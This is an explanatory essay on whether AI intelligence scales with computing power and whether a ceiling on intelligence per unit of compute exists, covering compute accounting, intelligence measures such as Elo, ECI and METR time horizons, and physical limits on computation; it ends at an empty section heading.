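# Does intelligence scale with computing power, and is there a ceiling on intelligence per unit of compute?

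## Compute, software and the three claims

Compute is the amount of calculation a computer does for a task. Since about 2012, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have used exponentially growing amounts of it, and their systems have become far more capable. This raises the questions of how far a system's intelligence depends on the compute it uses, and whether there is a maximum intelligence that any program could reach with a given amount of compute, however well it is written. Hardware and software have mostly improved together, so the historical record alone is not enough to separate the two questions.

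### Counting compute

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition, multiplication or similar step on real numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. A chip that sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day. Amounts of compute vary so widely that people in the field usually compare them by orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. An increase from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP is two OOMs.

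A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training is the process of setting them: the computer works through a huge body of text, cut into short fragments called tokens, and adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts each next token better. Developers spend this training compute once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, use the standard approximation for its size:

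training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Two of the six operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter, produce the model's prediction, and the other four work out the correction. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an expert assessment. The chip in the example above would need more than 3,000 years for a run of that size, so developers use many thousands of chips at once.

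Inference compute is what the finished model uses each time someone runs it. Inference needs only the two operations for prediction, so the example model uses about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for every token it reads or writes. That is tiny compared with the compute used for training, but it recurs with every token and every user.

Algorithmic efficiency measures software progress by how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Ho and colleagues call one algorithm twice as good as another if it gets the same test result with half the compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date, so it reflects both sources of progress. Suppose a laboratory in 2024 needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain score, and by 2026 better methods reach the same score with 10²³. A laboratory that uses 10²⁴ physical FLOP with the new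 methods has 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute in 2024 terms. It should get roughly the performance that the old methods would have given it with ten times as much physical compute.

This is only roughly true, because the gain can vary with scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer, the network design that most language models now use, with the older LSTM design. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient for an easy target and 29 times as efficient for a harder one. A figure for effective compute therefore means little without knowing which older method was used for comparison, and at what scale.

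### Three ways to spend more of it

Imagine that the owner of the 100-billion-parameter model comes into another 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as much again as the model cost to train.

The owner could put it into a larger training run. Doubling the training budget would be enough to train a new model with about 140 billion parameters on 2.8 trillion tokens of text. Every later use of the model would benefit, but would also take more compute because each token passes through a bigger network.

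The owner could instead keep the same model and let it think for longer. Current models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, try several approaches and check the results. At 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, the extra compute is enough for 6 trillion tokens of thinking. The two uses compete to some extent. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, notes that very large models may get in the way of long thinking, because each step takes so much compute.

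The same 6 trillion tokens could instead be split among more copies, for example six million producing a million tokens each, using the same number of FLOP as the long thinking. A model that thinks for longer can build each step on the ones before, whereas copies work in parallel and can't use each other's findings unless they exchange results. Genewein and colleagues point out that running more instances does not make an individual model more intelligent, though they think a large organisation of such workers could be much more capable than its members. Whether the extra compute has made "the system" more intelligent depends on whether that term refers to the model or the organisation.

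### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The first claim is that more compute raises intelligence when the software, or at least the general method, stays the same. This is not true of all software. More compute leads to better decisions only if the program uses it well, as Hutter (2012) remarks in *Can Intelligence Explode?*. Many AI programs do, giving a usable answer whenever they are stopped and a better one the longer they have run. Others gain nothing from the extra time.

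The second claim, the compute bound, is that a system with finite compute can have only limited intelligence, whatever program it runs. The third, the compute ceiling, is the more specific claim that each amount of compute has a maximum level of intelligence, which some program could reach and none could exceed. We can ask how far today's systems are below the ceiling only if such a maximum exists.

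None of these claims implies the others. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by always marking the first empty square would play no better on a computer a million times as fast, because it would choose the same moves. Yet the faster computer is still finite, so if the compute bound is true, there are things no program could do on it. A bad program performs far below that limit, and its performance doesn't show where the limit is.

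Conversely, more compute could raise intelligence even if the compute bound were false. Suppose a program improves every time its owner doubles the hardware. Someone might still be able to write a better program for the original machine, and then a better one still, without end. That sounds odd, and there are arguments against it, but the program's improvement on bigger machines is not evidence against it.

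A bound differs slightly from a ceiling, because a ceiling requires a scale on which all candidate programs can be ranked. Suppose one program uses a machine's whole capacity for chess and another uses it for languages. Finite compute limits both, but if nothing settles how much skill at chess counts for as much as a given skill at languages, neither program is better overall, and there may be no best one.

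Intelligent behavior can also be limited by the task itself. Hutter gives the example of tic-tac-toe, which has optimal strategies that a modest computer can play. Nobody can behave more intelligently than that within the game, so extra hardware cannot raise this task ceiling. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end, but Hutter considers that search computationally infeasible in our universe. Chess programs can therefore keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it, although the infeasibility of this one method does not prove that every other method must fail. When a system's score stops rising, it may lack the compute to improve, or it may have reached the task's ceiling.

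### How the question developed

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and those could do the same again. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". He also guessed that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intelligence at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost". He gave no derivation for this claim about the effect of extra hardware.

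Good did not think raw speed was enough. He expected computers to have pulse rates perhaps a million times the brain's, but by his figures the human cortex has about five billion neurons, all working in parallel. He concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" too. But he added that neurons are unreliable and the brain may spend much of its activity on redundancy, so a machine with reliable parts might need fewer operations.

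In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by scaling up from the retina. By his estimate, the retina performs about a million detections of edges and motion ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS, a level he expected home computers to reach before 2030.

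For Moravec, this explained AI's slow start. General computer power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the machines available to individual AI programs stayed at around 1 MIPS, and he says the field "marked time". After 1990 the power available to AI programs doubled every year, and programs began to read text and recognise speech. This account is partly persuasive, but it cannot show that hardware alone caused the progress, since Moravec himself describes how faster machines let researchers replace hand-written rules with programs that learn. His check against chess is weaker. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the power he assigned to a brain. The match supports his estimate only if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, a fraction Moravec considers plausible but did not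 measure.

Hardware that matched the brain's would still need software. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, treated hardware and software as separate problems. The best-known account of how they are connected is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research. He argued that researchers kept building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helped for a while until progress stalled. He attributed the breakthroughs to general methods that could use ever more computation, and named two, search and learning. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

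Sutton's essay argues for preferring ideas that keep improving as machines get faster, though people sometimes read it as saying that only compute matters. His chess example supports this less clearly than he suggests. Genewein and colleagues object that simply giving brute-force search more compute fails in virtually every realistic domain, including chess, and that breakthroughs come from making search more efficient. Deep Blue fits both descriptions, since it examined 200 million positions a second and judged them with scoring functions that its builders had tuned with the help of grandmasters.

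Sutton's essay doesn't address the most a fixed machine could do. Hutter, a theorist of machine intelligence, had considered that question seven years earlier. He imagined a society of software minds on a computer that never grows. They could still invent things and improve their own algorithms, but he thought an intelligence explosion "implausible" under those conditions. If the computer did grow and the society used the additional compute only to add members, each individual would still have bounded compute and therefore, he claimed, bounded intelligence. He asserts this compute bound there in a sentence, without proving it, and gives no figure for where it might lie.

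### Why forecasters want to know

Forecasting AI requires estimating how much compute there will be and what that compute will produce. Genewein and colleagues find the first easier to estimate, because compute has grown fairly steadily for a decade. They estimate that better hardware per dollar multiplies compute by about 1.5 each year, and rising investment multiplies it by another 2.5. Algorithmic efficiency adds a further factor of about 3, so effective compute grows about 11-fold a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3), which they round down to 10. Without the gains in algorithmic efficiency, it would grow less than 4-fold a year.

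Software also differs from the other factors because a better algorithm raises the output of every chip already in use, whereas better chips help only where somebody has bought and installed them. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, incorporates this difference. If the ceiling on intelligence per unit of compute lies far above present systems, AI could therefore advance by several orders of magnitude of effective compute on existing hardware. If the ceiling is close, software gains must soon run out, and progress will depend on how fast companies can build data centres.

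This matters to governments that regulate AI by counting FLOP. The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, then after two years a developer can train an equally capable model with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that inspectors would therefore have to monitor a growing share of the world's compute. It adds that AI systems may themselves take over the research that improves algorithms, which would shorten the time available. A training threshold also fails to count the capability developers gain by letting finished models think for longer. The *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* raises this problem for the EU rule and similar rules in the United States.

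## What it would mean to measure intelligence on a scale

A regulator can count the FLOP in a training run, but intelligence has no agreed unit. Anyone who says that intelligence scales with compute has therefore chosen a way to measure intelligence, often without mentioning it. The choice matters because the same systems can seem to improve steadily on one scale, ever faster on another and hardly at all on a third.

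### What the numbers have to mean

The weakest kind of scale is a ranking, which only puts systems in order. In a race, for example, the winner may have finished a second ahead of the runner-up or an hour ahead, and the ranking would be the same. A scale with equal intervals also makes the size of a gap meaningful. On the Celsius scale, the rise from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the rise from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero Celsius is only the freezing point of water. The kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature, so "twice as hot" makes sense there. Ratios also make sense for a count of FLOP, which has a true zero.

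The claim that more compute raises intelligence requires only a ranking. So does the claim that each amount of compute has a best possible program, meaning one that no other program outranks. The claim that intelligence grows with the logarithm of compute requires a scale with equal intervals, because it means that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of intelligence. Any claim about diminishing returns requires equal intervals too. "Twice as intelligent" also requires a true zero. So does a power law, because it means that doubling the compute always multiplies intelligence by the same factor. If 100 were added to every score, that factor would no longer be constant, though a logarithmic law would still hold.

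### A score over every environment

The most general measure is the Legg-Hutter score. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and gives its next action.
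- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.

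The result, Υ, lies between 0 and 1. Simple environments count for more because each extra bit needed to describe an environment halves its weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 30 bits, about a billionth.

Deep Blue would score very low on this measure. It would collect a great deal of reward in the chess environment, but chess takes many bits to describe and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. The learner takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. They conclude that it would score higher than Deep Blue, since it could exploit at least some regularity in a huge number of environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects to giving simple environments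 so much weight, pointing out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100.

Legg and Hutter deliberately leave compute out of the score. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They treat efficiency as a separate matter, and describe finding the algorithms with the most intelligence per unit of computational resources as a key goal of AI. The score is one way to define "intelligence" in that ratio, but it doesn't measure how much compute an agent needs.

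The score depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can calculate in general, so nobody can compute the exact score for any person or AI system. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating it by generating environments at random and testing the agent in a sample of them. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) addresses how to approximate the measure and acknowledges that the pure version is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

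A deeper problem is the choice of reference computer. An environment with a short description on one computer may need a long one on another, which changes its weight. Legg and Hutter knew that this could change how agents rank, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the computer was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the effect can be large. For any computable way of behaving, however foolish, they construct a reference computer that puts enormous weight on one environment. That environment gives normal rewards while the agent behaves in exactly that way, and no reward ever again once it does anything else. Measured with this computer, the foolish agent scores close to the maximum. AIXI, the idealised agent that scores highest on the original computer, can score close to the minimum on a different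 one. Nobody would choose such a computer for a serious test, but there is no accepted rule for choosing a natural one.

### Elo, and one series drawn several ways

A more practical method is to let systems compete. The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, gives each player a rating R and predicts how player A will do against player B:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

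A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or an expected score of 91%, and a lead of 800 means odds of 100 to 1. After a game, a player who did better than the formula predicted gains points and the opponent loses them.

The Elo formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating wouldn't change its predictions. Elo has equal intervals, in the sense that the same lead always predicts the same odds, but it has no true zero and no maximum. It reflects only results against other players in the pool, and it can't represent three programs where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The best human chess players have ratings a little above 2,800, while the lists that rank chess programs put the strongest at around 3,600. Those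 programs earned their points mostly against each other, so the two figures are only loosely comparable.

Suppose a developer builds five versions of a game-playing program. Each version after the first uses ten times the compute of the one before and gains 200 Elo points. These figures are invented, but everything after the second column follows from Elo's formula. The error rate is the share of available points that a version fails to win against the first version.

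| Compute | Elo rating | Odds against the first version | Error rate | Expected score against a champion at 2,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 10 | 2,200 | 3.2 to 1 | 24% | 3% |
| 100 | 2,400 | 10 to 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 2,600 | 32 to 1 | 3% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 2,800 | 100 to 1 | 1% | 50% |

The Elo ratings form a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. On the same axis, the odds rise ever more steeply, because they follow a power law in which four times the compute doubles them (they grow with its square root). The error rate comes close to a falling power law, and after the first few steps it shrinks to about a third of its previous value with every tenfold increase. But the first tenfold increase removes 26 percentage points of error and the last removes only 2, so someone looking at that column might think the program had almost stopped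 improving. The last column, which shows results against the champion, gives the opposite impression because each step brings a bigger gain than the one before.

All of these numbers describe the same programs playing the same games. The versions are in the same order in every column, and the compute needed for a given result is also the same. Going from scoring 1% against the champion to playing level takes 10,000 times as much compute. Since compute has a true zero and intelligence may not, it is often clearer to ask how much compute one system would need to match another than how much more intelligent the other is.

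Hutter used a similar change of scale to ask whether intelligence could "explode" if it had an upper limit. Suppose I is the intelligence of a chess program, with perfect play at I = 1, and programs improve until they approach 1. Replacing I with 1/(1 − I) turns 0.9 into 10, 0.99 into 100 and 0.999 into 1,000. The new value grows without limit as play approaches perfection, even though the programs play exactly as they did before the change of scale. If I is instead the expected score against the first version, the odds in the table are 1/(1 − I) − 1, which is almost the same transformation.

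Hutter finds the original scale more plausible. He says that adding 0.001 to a program's score makes it only slightly more intelligent, and that a program at 1 is a thousand times as intelligent as one at 0.001, but not infinitely more. This argument appeals to intuition and assumes that the score already has equal intervals and a true zero. Hutter also sees a reason for doubt, because in a society of agents all close to the maximum, a tiny advantage might decide which of them survive, as split seconds decide a sporting contest, though he admits that the analogy is weak.

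Rescaling a measure of intelligence does not remove the compute ceiling if the new scale ranks programs in the same order. The best program a machine could run is the same whether we measure it by I or by 1/(1 − I). But the gap between today's programs and the best one can look small on the first scale and enormous on the second.

### Two measures for current models

For language models, researchers mostly rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, and a new, harder one can't distinguish between older models that all score zero. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by joining 38 overlapping benchmarks, with results for 179 models, into one scale. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains a version called the Epoch Capabilities Index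 (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives its formula:

expected score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, which is its ECI. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is its slope, meaning how sharply scores rise with capability around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The fitting procedure estimates all three from the benchmark results, without using the models' release dates or training compute, so any relationship between ECI and compute that appears later has not been built in.

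The formula has the same shape as Elo's, with the benchmark as the opponent. One difference is that each benchmark has its own slope. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same improvement would look much larger to somebody who followed only ARC-AGI than to somebody who followed only WeirdML.

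The zero and the unit of the ECI are both arbitrary, so the percentage difference between two scores has no meaning. Epoch AI sets the scale so that the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, which is 15% more. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, where zero is the difficulty of a benchmark called WinoGrande, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting scores 2.65, which is 46% more. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark for computer science research, uses a similar index and puts its zero at the model Kimi K2.7, purely as a reference point.

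Gaps between scores are supposed to be more meaningful. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But this depends on the form of the equation. If we replaced every C with e^C and every D with e^D, and rewrote the equation to match, it would predict exactly the same benchmark scores, but a model series that had climbed in equal steps would now grow exponentially.

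Like Elo, ECI has no maximum. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 167. The index covers only what its benchmarks test, and developers can inflate a model's score by optimising the model for those tests. A highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its field.

The evaluation organisation METR uses a unit that is easier to interpret. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. METR times people on a set of tasks, lets the model attempt them, and fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of the human time:

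probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β is the steepness of the curve and h is the horizon, the value of t at which the model succeeds half the time. This scale does have a true zero, so a two-hour horizon is twice a one-hour horizon, but a model with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as intelligent. A two-hour task may be a string of easy steps or may need an idea that most people would never have, and the measure treats both the same. It also leaves out reliability beyond the 50% level, and the set of tasks limits what METR can measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) lists a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

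We can compare these two measures directly. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score C predicts the time horizon fairly well through the equation

time horizon = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. By their estimate, the best models gain about 0.55 units of capability a year. That is a straight line over time, but in the equation it multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6 every year, which is exponential growth. Whether AI progress is linear or exponential therefore depends, at least for these models, on which scale we use.

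Some conclusions depend less on the choice of scale. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI systems, measured gaps in capability with the ECI. It then repeated the analysis with Chatbot Arena's Elo ratings, which are based on people's choices between chatbots' answers, and with an index from the company Artificial Analysis. A threshold of 12 ECI points became 94.7 Elo points, or 5.0 points on the Artificial Analysis index, but the two findings the audit rechecked had the same direction on all three scales.

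### Whether there is one thing to measure

All four measures produce a single number, but some critics doubt that intelligence is a single quantity. Kevin Kelly points out in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that nobody has scientific grounds for ranking animals as different as an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but humans outdo squirrels in most other ways. Kelly expects artificial minds to vary in the same way, because engineers always face trade-offs and can't make one design the best at everything.

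Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. But there are so many possible goals and environments that, in their view, any way of sorting and weighting them must be arbitrary. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and an equally plausible one might give a very different result. They think AI makes the problem worse because it is "strange intelligence", which can combine superhuman ability with errors that few people would make. Depending on how much those errors count, the same system could rank above or below a human.

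One reply is that an average over tasks is well defined even if a system does brilliantly on some and terribly on others. Genewein and colleagues treat the Legg-Hutter score as such an average, and suggest limiting it to tasks of current and future human interest if the set of all computable tasks seems too broad. They accept that real systems may be this uneven, and say they use the score as a formal grounding, not a literal measurement. Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't deny that a single number can exist, but object that there are many such numbers and no good reason to prefer one. Leike and Hutter's result supports this objection, because even weighting tasks by simplicity requires choosing a reference computer.

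The better reply is empirical. If systems that do well on one task also do well on most others, the choice among sensible sets of weights hardly changes their order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this when they say that a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that abilities correlate weakly. Among language models, the correlation is fairly strong. Using one capability number per model, Ho and colleagues predicted scores with an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 0.81 on those with more than 40. In *FrontierCS 2*, the fitted index and the plain pass rate put the AI agents in almost the same order.

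Anthropic's Claude models did better than their capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and at least one did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things.

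Scores could also be correlated without any single underlying ability, because developers train their models on similar text and each generation usually gets both more compute and better methods. The pattern also breaks down when humans are included. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, added human results to Epoch AI's data. Some benchmarks were trivial for humans but hard for models, which doesn't fit a single scale of difficulty, so the post tried a version with four separate abilities. One number may be good enough for comparing language models with each other, but it is much less reliable for comparing them with humans.

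Kelly also claimed that there was no evidence of intelligence growing exponentially by any measure, and that only the inputs to AI were growing that fast. He wrote this before the ECI or the time horizon existed. Progress since then has been exponential on the time horizon but not on the ECI, so his claim can't be settled without choosing a scale.

For a short list of tasks, systems can sometimes be ranked without choosing weights, by calling one more intelligent than another only if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that over all computable environments, no agent is better than any other in this sense. However sensibly one agent behaves, some environment rewards a rival for behaving differently. A useful ranking and a compute ceiling therefore both require a limited set of tasks or a set of weights.

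## The argument that computation limits intelligence

Once we have chosen a set of tasks and decided how much each one counts, there is a short argument that a finite computer must have limited intelligence:

1. Intelligent behaviour comes from physical computation.
2. The laws of physics give any finite device a finite memory and a finite number of operations per second.
3. A device with finite memory can run only finitely many programs, so at least one of them scores as high as any program on that device can.
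4. The device can therefore never be more intelligent than it is when it runs that program.

This is the most obvious way to derive the compute bound, but it shows only that a best program exists. That program might be perfect, as it is for tic-tac-toe. Finite compute is a real limit only if there are also tasks that no program on the device can do but that a larger device could. Showing this takes a separate argument, and the clearest one comes from a theorem about prediction.

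AI systems are programs running on chips, so it is easy to accept that their intelligent behaviour comes from computation. The same claim about brains is more controversial, but a limit on machines doesn't depend on it. The harder problem is deciding where the system ends. An AI agent that can search the web uses the memory and processors of thousands of other computers, so the chip it runs on doesn't set the limit on what it can do. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (Özkural, 2015) avoids this problem by considering only self-contained computations, which can't send queries over the internet or even use a power cord. The argument also works for other systems if the boundary includes everything they use.

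### Physical limits on computing

The best-known physical limit on computing concerns heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer must release a minimum amount of energy whenever it erases a bit of information:

minimum energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. This minimum exists because the basic laws of physics never turn two different states into the same state, as Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). If a computer resets a bit to 0 whatever its value was, the information about the old value has to go somewhere else. When it goes into the random motion of molecules, the result is heat. Ordinary arithmetic erases bits all the time, because nobody can recover two numbers from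 their sum alone.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note from a research organisation, uses this limit to estimate how much more efficient chips could become. One joule is enough for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. A FLOP on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and gives out one, which loses 8 bits, and the intermediate steps lose a few more. The note rounds this to 10 erasures per FLOP:

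3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule ÷ 10 erasures per FLOP = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule

Today's chips manage about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, so they could improve by a factor of about 3 million, or 6.5 OOMs, before reaching the Landauer limit. Training the 100-billion-parameter model described earlier took 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would use about 33,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity at today's efficiency. At the Landauer limit it would use 11 watt-hours, less than most phone batteries hold. Only about 2 of the 6.5 OOMs look achievable with the current approach to making chips, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Forethought cites.

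Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information, so a computer could avoid it by using reversible operations. Flipping a bit is reversible, since flipping it again restores the old value. Lloyd describes a 1973 proof that a computer can carry out any calculation using only reversible steps. In principle, such a computer would not have to release any heat, and engineers have built reversible circuits that waste considerably less energy than ordinary ones. In practice, every machine makes errors, and removing an error means erasing information, which is subject to Landauer's limit. So the 6.5 OOMs are a limit for conventional chips, and reversible chips might do better.

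If computing can be almost free of heat, something else has to limit the number of operations. Lloyd found that limit in quantum mechanics, in which a system needs a minimum time to change from one distinguishable state to another, and the minimum is shorter when the system has more energy:

maximum operations per second = 2E / (π × ħ)

E is the system's average energy and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd applied this to an "ultimate laptop", a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If it could use all the energy in its mass (E = mc²), it would perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Splitting the energy among parallel processors would not change the total, because each would run more slowly. Lloyd calculated the maximum memory, about 2 × 10³¹ bits, from the number of distinguishable states that a kilogram of matter can take in that volume.

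Hans-Joachim Bremermann had earlier proposed a similar limit of c²/h, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram, which is a quarter of Lloyd's figure. Lloyd notes that critics said Bremermann had misinterpreted the uncertainty relation between energy and time.

Nobody expects to build the ultimate laptop, because its memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion and clearing its errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the Sun's power output. For a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus, Lloyd estimates about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. That is still 25 orders of magnitude more than a chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, although a FLOP involves many elementary operations.

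Later theoretical work describes quantum computers that could avoid the link between energy and speed, so the speed limit may not be final. But the argument depends more on the memory limit. A machine with n bits of memory has only 2ⁿ possible states. If it runs long enough without new input or random events, it must return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on, so extra time can't make up for a lack of memory indefinitely.

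These limits apply to operations and bits. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, tries to go further and derive a limit on intelligence itself. He measures intelligence, I, as a weighted sum of a system's scores on a fixed list of tasks, and assumes that it is at most proportional to the number of irreversible operations N that the system performs:

I ≤ α × N

The constant α is the most intelligence that the system gets out of each irreversible operation. Since each of these operations costs at least k × T × ln 2, a system that runs for a time τ needs a power of at least

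k × T × ln 2 × I / (α × τ)

Better hardware can bring a system closer to this minimum, but only a better algorithm, with a higher α, can lower the minimum itself.

The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that I can't exceed α × N. Perrier defends this by arguing that planning involves comparing possible futures and discarding most of them, which loses information. That is plausible for many planners, but it doesn't show that intelligence must be proportional to the information lost, and he acknowledges that it is unclear how far his approach generalises. Physics also sets no maximum for α. If programmers could keep raising it, the same power would support ever more intelligence, and ruling that out requires an argument about programs.

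### The best program for a given machine

Early AI theory mostly aimed at perfect rationality, which means always taking the action with the highest expected value given what the agent knows. Working out that action takes time, so no real agent can do it in a complicated environment. A less demanding goal is a program that finds the right action eventually, but a chess program of this kind may take 10⁵⁰ times longer than the game's time limit allows (Russell and Subramanian, *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, 1995).

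They proposed a different standard, bounded optimality, in which an agent does as well as possible with the computing resources it has. The definition is

l_opt = the program l in L_M with the highest V(l, M, **E**)

- M is the machine, which runs a program one time step at a time.
- L_M is the finite set of all programs that M can run.
- **E** is a set of environments, each with a probability.
- V is the score that M can expect to get in those environments when it runs program l.

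The definition accounts for time because the environment keeps changing while the program runs. Russell and Subramanian call a behaviour computable if some program eventually produces its actions, and feasible on M only if a program on M produces them on time. Far fewer behaviours are feasible on M than are computable.

Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess computer with 8 megabytes of program memory. This is about 67 million bits, enough for at most 2⁶⁷'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Each program has an expected score against a given population of grandmasters under tournament rules, even though most of the programs wouldn't play legal chess. Because the number of programs is finite, at least one must have the highest expected score. Russell and Subramanian don't identify it.

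They could identify the best program for some simpler machines, such as a mail sorter that has to read the address on each letter before the next one arrives. The sorter has a list of decision procedures, each with a running time and a quality. With a fixed deadline, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. In one of their examples, the procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is 6 seconds, the machine can do no better than 0.5. A machine twice as fast could finish the slowest procedure in 3.5 seconds and score 0.7, but even a machine a hundred times as fast could not score higher, because the list has no better procedure.

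The proof that a best program exists is sound because it relies only on finite memory and a fixed way of scoring. Those assumptions are too weak to show how good the best program is, how much better it is than the programs people have written, or how anyone could find it. Which program is best also depends on the environments people choose and the probabilities they assign to them.

### Tasks that need a bigger machine

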